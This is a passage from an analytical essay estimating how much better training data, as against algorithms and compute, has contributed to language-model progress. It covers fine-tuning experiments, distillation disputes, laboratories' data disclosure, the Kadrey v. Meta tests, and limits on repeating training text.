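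Density also depends on what the benchmarks test. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as when an institution was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests it can store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have predicted 1.29 points a month.

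Li treats this as refuting the law for factual knowledge, but accepts the law for skills such as reasoning. That fits MobileLLM-R2's strength in mathematics and weakness on MMLU. The training text may still have improved. A filter that favours educational pages may well discard pages that mention obscure institutions, and so improve a model's reasoning while reducing its knowledge of the facts Li tested.

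### Comparisons at equal compute

The best-known comparisons between small models all change the amount of compute as well as the data:

| Comparison | Pretraining compute of the first model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B | 8.6 times more | Text, tokeniser, help from a larger model |
| MobileLLM-R1 and Qwen3-0.6B | 5 times less | Text, model size, fine-tuning |
| MobileLLM-R2 and OLMo-3 7B | 14 times less | Text, model size, fine-tuning, distillation |

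Developers' experiments in choosing data are more informative. For MobileLLM-R1, Zhao and colleagues found that their chosen mix gave a lower loss on code, mathematics and general knowledge than equal sampling from the same sources, under a fixed token budget. For MobileLLM-R2, they tested each candidate mix in a training run of 50 billion tokens.

They also tested "bridge data", synthetic documents that connect different subjects, for example by explaining computer code in ordinary language. Adding these documents raised scores on all 19 benchmarks, by an average of 1.27 percentage points. Generating the 108 billion tokens of documents with Llama 3 8B took at least 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 10% of MobileLLM-R2's pretraining compute, so even this comparison does not hold total compute fixed.

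Such experiments compare different versions of a modern dataset, so their gains are weak evidence of how much data has improved since Chinchilla. *DataComp-LM* kept the training recipe fixed and included older datasets, so its threefold to sixfold multipliers are better evidence of that improvement than any comparison between released models.

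## Data used after pretraining: expert examples, practice tasks and distillation

Most of the experiments described so far, including *DataComp-LM*, concern pretraining. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found that data contributed more than recipes at that stage, but they point out that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which they did not study. Regressions on published models hardly cover reinforcement learning either.

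### Examples and practice tasks

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives a pretrained model questions with good answers and trains it to predict the answers token by token, as in pretraining. For a reasoning model, each example also includes a trace, which is the written working that leads to the answer. Human experts or a stronger model can write the examples. The method is old and simple, so when a new set of examples produces a better model, the improvement clearly comes from the data.

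In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer supplies tasks and a program that checks the answers, such as tests for code. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The tasks and checkers are data, but the model writes the text it learns from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes the process as a kind of synthetic data generation that uses compute to find good examples.

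Training on practice tasks only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it solves a problem 1% of the time. Eight attempts have about an 8% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. If fine-tuning on expert examples beforehand raises the success rate to 20%, eight attempts have an 83% chance. Expert examples can therefore replace a lot of compute, and so can an algorithm that learns more from each rare success.

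Patel concludes that developers need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field they want a model to master. Millidge disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one reasoning model from an ordinary pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, although this was less efficient. In his view, the usual obstacles are engineering, unreliable checkers, and a shortage of varied tasks that models can't cheat on. Tasks and checkers are also data, so his objection applies to expert examples, not to data in general.

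Some behaviors are hard to teach by example. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay by lvwerra, discusses teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know something. A dataset written in advance can't reflect what a particular model knows, so the model only learns to refuse certain kinds of questions at a certain rate. Reinforcement learning can respond to the model's own mistakes.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples

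Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few examples a reasoning model needs. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

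Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Other developers had fine-tuned models of the same size on larger sets:

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | – | – | 26.7% | 49.0% |
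| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-preview | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

The number of examples is not all that matters, since the s1 model beat Sky-T1 on AIME 2024 with a seventeenth as many. But the difference was only two of 30 problems, or about 7 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 9 points for a single run with a score near 50%.

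In control experiments, choosing 1,000 examples at random, picking only the longest traces, or selecting only for variety gave AIME scores about 30% worse on average. Training on all 59,000 examples was not much better than training on the selected 1,000. The answers did not all have to be right, since a grading model judged only 53.6% of those in the final set correct. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the successor, s1.1, replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1. Muennighoff and colleagues report that this gave a better model.

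So few examples, many of them wrong, could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. If so, the result is partly due to Qwen's pretraining. lvwerra notes that Qwen's developers collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, including synthetic data, for a sister model, Qwen2.5-Math. The same 1,000 examples might have done little for a model pretrained on ordinary web pages.

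### A thousand tests of reasoning data

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran many more experiments, over 1,000 in all, for *OpenThoughts*. They built datasets in several steps and varied one step at a time. For each version, they generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code and science, and held back four more until the end.

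The source of the questions made a large difference, even though the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the answers. Training on one source of coding questions gave an average score of 27.5% on the coding benchmarks, while training on another gave only 7.0%. The model scored about 17% before this training, so the second source made it worse.

Several results contradict common ideas about data quality:

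- Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture of eight or 16.
- Removing wrong answers brought no significant improvement, which fits the s1 result.
- Filters of the kind used for pretraining text did worse than choosing questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response.
- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the benchmarks.

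Asking the teacher model for up to 16 answers to each question also helped a great deal, but mainly because it produced more data.

The team's successive datasets give some idea of how much of the improvement came from quality. Between the first and third, the number of examples grew from 17,000 to about a million, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 60.7%. Quantity and quality both changed, so these scores don't show how much each contributed. The fourth dataset was only about 20% larger than the third, but the score rose again, to 69.0%. On the 2025 AIME problems, which the team had held out, the score rose from 38.7% with the third dataset to 53.3% with the fourth. Most of that gain probably came from better questions and a better teacher.

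The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, did not improve on every test. It scored 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, down from 12.7% before fine-tuning.

### Better algorithms for the same kind of training

Algorithms also matter in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which improvements to the algorithm changed the slope of the training curve. Such a gain grows with compute, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so a small experiment would underestimate it.

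These results can't be compared with those of Guha and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning and report benchmark points rather than compute multipliers. A fair comparison would need a crossed design like Patel and Han's, with old and new algorithms each trained on old and new tasks.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the combined gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) by comparing early reasoning models with ordinary ones. They found it was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, and judged it as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Annual rates for post-training are harder to find. The main one that Epoch AI knows of is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, given without any reasoning.

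The tenfold gain can't be split between data and algorithms because the first reasoning models introduced new tasks and a new way of learning from them together, and neither would have achieved much alone.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which a multiplier based on training compute leaves out. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without any more training by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. But extra compute per question doesn't explain all of the improvement. When they had the original Qwen model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it still scored lower than the fine-tuned model.

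The fine-tuning experiments seem to favour data, since they reproduce much of the gain with an old method and new examples. However, those examples came from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The student model's gain therefore comes from data, but the field first achieved that gain with an algorithm and a set of tasks.

### Distillation from stronger models

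Guha and colleagues collected results that allow a rough comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning in small models. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% on 12 benchmarks. Two other teams trained that model further with reinforcement learning. AceReason used 57,000 tasks and raised the average to 52.9%, while Skywork used 119,000 and raised it to 51.6%. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3% without reinforcement learning, though it started from a different Qwen model. At this size, better examples from a teacher can apparently raise scores as much as reinforcement learning does.

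Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, came fairly close to R1 on MATH (83.9% compared with 97.3%) but fell far behind on AIME (28.9% compared with 79.8%). The essay estimates that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Its guess for a broad range of abilities is a several-fold reduction.

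Distillation has also become a political dispute. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation, saying they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and distillation a common practice, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

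The advisory doesn't estimate how much the extracted data improved any model. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 up to mid-2025, but those two models were released later that year, so they could only have contributed to later updates.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne). Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's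 o1 into 10,750 examples for further training a Qwen model. These findings show that distillation is widespread, but they don't establish how much it has contributed to Chinese models' progress.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, has tried to estimate the importance of distillation from the amount of data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that these exchanges total 150–400 billion tokens, nearly all collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, so Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubts that it was crucial.

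Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. He may be right, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't prove it. At his estimate of 10,000–25,000 tokens each, they total 1.5–3.8 billion tokens, close to what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into small models. A better reason to expect a small effect is that DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to grade answers and to rewrite politically sensitive ones.

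He mainly argues that reinforcement learning at scale needs the model's own attempts, which nobody can copy from another company. Generating them takes most of the compute. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that distillation is most useful for getting a model started in a new domain, and that its share of the final performance has fallen as reinforcement learning has grown. He also writes that the best teacher is often not the strongest model, as Guha and colleagues found with QwQ-32B. Millidge likewise thinks that Chinese developers would not slow down much without access to American models. He argues that Western companies do something similar to distillation when they pay human experts for worked solutions, and that China has plenty of experts too.

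The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on Kimi K3. Neither has published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

Epoch AI takes a position in between. In its essay, it guesses that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold, without closing it, for companies with about a tenth of the leading laboratories' compute. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although Epoch AI admits that its numbers are patchy.

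### The argument from quick catch-up

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable parameters have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Patel argues that competitors can catch up this quickly because data is the real driver of AI progress in general. Catching up would be harder if hyperparameters, training tricks and small changes to the architecture mattered most, because those stay hidden, while anyone can collect a model's outputs.

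But training methods do spread. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how and replicate it. Researchers change jobs, and many Chinese developers publish their methods. Epoch AI gives an example from biology. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had come fairly close to reproducing it with little public information and no access to its training tricks.

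However, a competitor who queries a model sees only its answers, not its pretraining text or the tasks and checkers used in reinforcement learning. Whether competitors can copy something doesn't depend simply on whether it is data or an algorithm.

A more serious problem is that Patel infers how leaders get ahead from how followers catch up. If a laboratory invents a better reinforcement learning algorithm and its model learns to reason, a competitor can catch up entirely through data by fine-tuning on that model's answers, even though the original advance was entirely algorithmic. We would expect fast copying of outputs whether the original advance came from data or algorithms. lvwerra also favours a data-first view, but accepts that reinforcement learning may unlock an ability before distillation spreads it.

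The length of the lag doesn't settle the question either. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Training compute grew about 4.6-fold a year between 2014 and 2023. If software progress adds another tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, effective compute grows 46-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good software would then be about seven months behind. Ho's full range for software progress is 2- to 50-fold a year, which gives an expected lag of 5 to 12 months.

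The observed lag is therefore about what a tenfold compute gap would produce if Chinese and American developers had similar software. Chinese developers could have reached that level of software by copying outputs, copying methods or doing their own research. Models that companies keep for internal use would better test whether copying outputs is the explanation, since competitors can't distil them. If competitors matched those models just as quickly, copying outputs could not explain how they kept up.

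## What is known about closed laboratories' data

The controlled experiments on data all use public text, and the regressions depend heavily on models whose developers published their parameter and token counts. The companies with the most capable models now publish much less about their training than they did in 2020.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of training data, with the number of tokens in each, its share of the training mix, and how many times training went through it. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix, and two collections of books made up 16%, but OpenAI did not say which books they contained. The paper also reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so readers could calculate that training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Three years later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4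 left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had built its dataset.

More recent documents are similarly vague. According to the Business Insider article *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), Meta said only that Llama 4's training data combined public and licensed material with information from Meta's own products. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose data composition or parameter counts for several of their largest models, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

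*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Revisions to the indicators for the 2025 edition may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

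Companies that release a model's parameters don't necessarily disclose information about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models feature in much of the research on software progress, averaged only 30 points. IBM scored 95, so detailed disclosure is possible, at least for a company that isn't competing to build the most capable model.

The EU's AI Act, one of two laws that now require some disclosure, makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must list their main sources, including the most heavily used web domains, and say whether they used synthetic data. But they can give the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10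 trillion. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3's 36 trillion fall into the same range. Regulators can request fuller documentation, including training compute, but the public does not see it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover sources, cleaning, licensing and any use of synthetic data, but it can give sizes as ranges. A developer could comply with the law without publishing its training compute, the share of its text that is synthetic, or any measure of how much its data improved the model.

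### How the gaps distort estimates

Token counts are the most important missing information, because outsiders can't calculate training compute without them. Suppose a new model with 100 billion parameters matches an older one that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If its developer used 10 trillion tokens, the compute multiplier is 3.3. If the developer used 30 trillion, the multiplier is only 1.1, which leaves little software progress to attribute to either data or algorithms. An outsider who assumes 10 trillion tokens when the developer used 30 trillion will therefore credit better data or algorithms with a gain that came from more tokens.

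Undisclosed synthetic data can also make training look more efficient than it was. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁶, an apparent compute multiplier of 10. If a teacher model with 200 billion parameters generated 5 trillion tokens of the training text, that took another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the multiplier falls to 8.3. If the developer kept only one in ten of the teacher's drafts, generating them took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the multiplier falls to 3.3. To correct for this, an outsider would need to know the size of the teacher, the number of synthetic tokens and the share of drafts the developer discarded.

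A third problem with the controlled experiments is that Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data comes from comparing public datasets, and private ones may be years ahead. If private data is two years ahead, at the 1.51-fold yearly improvement they found, the gain becomes 27-fold. Data's share then rises from 66% to 72%, ignoring the overlap between the gains from data and recipes. But private recipes are probably ahead too. If they are also two years ahead, at Patel and Han's rate for recipes, data's share returns to 66%. Secrecy therefore biases the share only if laboratories are further ahead in data than in recipes, or the reverse.

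Closed laboratories may be further ahead in data than in methods. Anyone can copy a published method, but a public dataset can't easily include licensed books, users' conversations or solutions written by paid experts. However, nobody outside a laboratory knows which of its methods remain unpublished.

Outsiders also can't adjust benchmark scores for test questions that appeared in the training text. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores. Regressions don't fill any of these gaps, because the developer effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated don't separate private datasets from teacher models and good engineering.

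### Internal tests in Kadrey v. Meta

Laboratories measure the value of their data. One Meta engineer mentioned running more than 100 ablations while developing Llama 4 and earlier models, according to *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models*. Companies seldom publish the results, but the lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* made some of Meta's public. Thirteen authors sued the company for training Llama on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate collections such as Library Genesis (LibGen).

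In the best-documented tests, Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose by 4.5% when the books were a mix of fiction, science and technology, and by 6% when they were all fiction. Scores on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, rose by as much as 5.5%.

Replacing text, rather than adding to it, is the right way to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. But converting the reported results into a compute multiplier requires knowing how quickly the same model's scores rise with compute. BoolQ is also a poor test for this purpose, since Magnusson and colleagues found that its results can hardly be predicted from small training runs. The difference between 4.5% and 6% may be mostly noise, since it would be surprising if science books made the model worse at answering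 factual questions.

The gains also do not show that the model learned facts from the books. The article cites a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*, and quotes the computer scientist Nick Vincent as saying that a model could only know this from Tolkien's books. But BoolQ normally supplies an encyclopaedia passage with each question, so the books may instead have made the model better at reading.

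Other internal documents conflict on how useful LibGen was. Meta first downloaded it in October 2022 to find out whether books were worth licensing. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from the book authors suing Meta, quotes a note about tests of LibGen fiction that December, which concluded that "the upside from using these is negligible" and that the legal limitations were significant. Farrell's *Departing from history to share a very personal story* quotes another filing, in which LibGen is "essential to meet SOTA numbers across all categories" (SOTA means state of the art). That remark reads like an argument for getting permission to use the books, and it gives no measurement. The December note at least refers to results, though they may apply only to one early model.

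Both sides chose evidence that suited their legal arguments. The authors cited the "negligible" result to show that Meta had copied millions of books without training on that first download, so it could not defend the copying as necessary for training. In the same brief, they argued that Meta valued books as particularly high-quality data. To show that no market existed for licensing the authors' books, Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that any individual book contributes negligibly to a model's performance. Futurism's *Book Worms* reports that Meta's expert put the effect of a single book at less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, no different from noise.

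Meta's claim about single books could be true even if books as a whole help a lot. If two million books together improve a score by 5%, the average book contributes 0.0000025%, which no experiment could detect. The expert's figure is therefore no evidence of how much books as a whole contributed to Llama.

In June 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on the training claim in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown that Llama would harm sales of their books. The court did not need to estimate how much the books had helped. It accepted that books are especially valuable for training because they are well written and stay coherent over long stretches. It also noted that about two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl.

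Researchers outside the laboratories have also tried to measure the value of pirated books. *Cloze Encounters* studied the effect of Books3, a collection that Meta used for Llama, by testing whether models could fill in a missing name in a short passage. The law professor Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this measures recall of particular passages rather than general ability. His objection seems right, because a model can score well on such a test by memorising a novel, without being any better at mathematics or even at discussing novels.

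### What companies pay for data

Closed laboratories' spending on data is easier to observe than the data itself. Beren Millidge argues that data drives progress, and cites as evidence two companies that supply training data, Scale AI and Surge AI. He estimates that each has revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI laboratories. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Laboratories also need environments for reinforcement learning, such as replicas of the Airbnb or Amazon websites in which a model can learn to complete tasks.

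Millidge acknowledges that companies spend much more on compute than on data. He thinks it plausible that spending on data is growing just as fast, by a factor of three to four a year, but says he lacks the evidence to claim this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes more cautiously that better data almost certainly improves the best models, since companies would not otherwise pay billions of dollars a year for it, but that the size of the effect is unknown.

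The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that paying more experts to produce data is a main driver of progress. He estimates that if each company's spending on human-made examples were fixed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25% slower. He thinks this spending isn't very large or growing especially fast, and that companies spend more on researchers and far more on compute for experiments. Consistent with this, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly for purposes other than the final training runs of released models. By Millidge's figures, the $5 billion is more than twice the combined revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI from all their customers.

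Greenblatt gives other reasons. AI systems can increasingly produce training data and practice environments themselves. He argues that most labelling needs good judgement rather than expertise beyond the model's. Skills also seem to transfer between fields. Anthropic does not appear to employ large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

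Much of this disagreement is about paid experts, not data quality. Greenblatt counts work on better data mixtures, such as the public dataset FineWeb, as research and development. The same work counts as data progress if data is credited with any gain that reaches the model through its training material. For example, the experiments in *DataComp-LM* used about 1.2 million H100 hours, which would cost less than $4 million at the price Karpathy paid for nanochat. A company would record this as experiment compute, although the result was a dataset. So Greenblatt could be right about expert labelling and Millidge about data. Checking this would require knowing how much of the laboratories' experiment compute goes into testing data.

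Even complete financial accounts would not show how much data has contributed to progress. A company decides how much to spend on data by comparing what it expects to gain from another million dollars of data with what it expects from the same amount of compute. Its spending therefore reflects the perceived value of a little more data, and is a poor measure of the value of the data it already has. For example, Common Crawl is free, but Llama would have been a far worse model without it.

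Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million to license books. According to a brief by authors suing the company, Meta signed four small deals in 2023. It gave up on licensing after finding that LibGen already contained most of the books on offer from certain publishers. Because Meta spent little on books only after finding a free source, its low spending is not evidence of how useful the books were.

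Greenblatt's 25% is also not an estimate of data's share of progress, because his scenario still leaves each company with $100 million a year. Companies would presumably spend that on the most useful examples first, so cutting the budget to zero could have a much larger effect.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Executives know the results of their own companies' experiments, so their statements could in principle fill some of the gaps. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that laboratories regularly find compute multipliers. Many are small, around 1.2-fold; some are about 2-fold, and a few are about 10-fold. He estimated the combined rate in 2020 at about 1.68-fold a year and added, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year."

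A laboratory could reach that rate with two 2-fold improvements or about eight 1.2-fold ones. Amodei does not say how many of the improvements come from data. His examples in the passage are architectural changes and ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. He may have left data out because it contributed little, because he considers it a separate matter, or because he was only giving examples.

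He also measures the gains in dollars, so they include savings that do not reduce the number of operations. Suppose a company moves to a larger cluster and the usable share of its chips' capacity falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring it back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times cheaper but takes the same number of operations. If such improvements accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the fourfold gain, a factor of about 2.7 would be left for data and algorithms together, with no way to divide it between them. The guess is a sign that someone with access to private results believes progress is fast.

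### What laboratories could publish

A laboratory could let outsiders estimate data's share without naming a single source or describing its architecture. It would need to run a four-model crossed experiment at small scale and publish how much compute each combination of recipe and data needs to reach the same score. For example:

| Recipe | Data | Relative compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 |
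| Old | New | 20 |
| New | Old | 40 |
| New | New | 10 |

Here the new data alone gives a 5-fold gain, the new recipe alone 2.5-fold, and both together 10-fold. Data's Shapley share is 65%. Public experiments have been too small to test whether that share changes with compute, but repeating the experiment at two or three larger scales would show whether it does.

For released models, the most useful additional figures would be the total number of training tokens, the number of unique tokens, and the compute used for synthetic data, including rejected drafts. Scores on tests written after the training data was collected would help show how much of a gain comes from text that resembles the benchmarks. A laboratory could still make its data team look good by comparing new data with a weak old dataset, so an outside auditor would have to check the choice of baseline.

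Such figures would show competitors how well a laboratory is doing, but not how to copy it. The legal risk is also smaller than with Meta's tests, because a multiplier for an entire dataset doesn't measure the benefit of any one owner's work. Vincent suggests that companies keep ablation results private partly because a measured benefit from particular books or articles would help their owners demand payment.

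## Whether gains from data can continue

The 12-fold gain from data that Patel and Han report between 2019 and 2025 is equally consistent with steady improvement and with one large step, so we can't use it to predict how quickly data will improve from now on. A steady gain of about 1.5-fold a year would reach 144-fold by 2031. If the gain instead came from one step, such as the move from a small collection of linked pages to filtered scrapes of the whole web, and that step is complete, it would stay at 12-fold.

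Gains could also shrink gradually. Successive two-year gains of 4.2-fold, 2.0-fold and 1.4-fold would also multiply to about 12. Each is roughly the square root of the one before, and if that pattern continued forever, all future gains together would multiply the total by only another 1.4.

### Choosing from a fixed stock

Gains from filtering are probably closer to a one-time improvement. A filter selects from existing text, and for any given test and compute budget, some selection is best. Once developers get close to that selection, a better filter would improve results by almost nothing.

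*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier with overtraining, developers would be training on datasets about as large as the stock of public human-written text. Mohri and colleagues cite this research for an estimate of 200–500 trillion tokens in that stock. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites about 400 trillion tokens and a date of 2028.

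A rough calculation gives a similar date. Kazdan and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, on up to 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of 400 trillion. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows only 3%. If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, fourfold growth in compute means twice as many tokens each year. At that rate, training sets would grow tenfold in a little over three years, reaching 400 trillion tokens in 2028.

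Reaching that date would not necessarily stop progress. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, but training sets kept growing after that. The estimates also leave out private text and writing that companies pay for.

There is already a shortage of strictly filtered text. To train on 40 trillion tokens without repeating any, a developer would have to keep about a sixth of the pool from which DCLM-Baseline was filtered, rather than the best 1.6%. As training runs grow, developers have to filter less selectively, and Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that filtering's advantage eventually disappears.

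### Repeating text

Developers can stretch the stock by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and summarised the value of repetition in a formula for effective data:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* describes how slowly repeated text loses its value. The formula approximates a series in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total has a ceiling. They estimated R* at about 15, which puts the ceiling at 16 times U. For DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens, this gives:

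| Passes over the text | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 | 14 trillion |
| 16 | 10.5 | 40 trillion |
| 64 | 15.8 | 60 trillion |
| Unlimited | 16 | 61 trillion |

The first few times a model repeats its training text, the repetition is almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. But repetition is another one-time gain. If the demand for tokens doubles every year, four passes cover just under two years of growth, and even unlimited passes cover only four years.

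Research from 2026 suggests that the formula is too generous about heavy repetition. Under the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model can start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treat repeated tokens as fresh ones but add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, with N for the number of parameters and P for a fitted constant, the penalty is:

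P × R × N/U

The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. In a test with 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. A more detailed version of the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Of the two trained models, the larger had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error (17.7 compared with 19.3).

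*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. That is about five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300.

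*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate. It lets R* vary with model and dataset size. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, its fitted constants give an R* of about 1.5, so even unlimited repetition would be worth only as much as having 2.5 times as much fresh data. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the paper's largest model, which had 600 million parameters.

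The two groups also disagree about whether repeated text becomes more or less valuable as tokens per parameter rise. Chai and Xiong find that it becomes more valuable, and their evidence seems stronger because they read the value directly from measured runs on fresh text. Qin and colleagues infer the value from a fitted scaling law, where a small error in loss can become a large error in the estimate.

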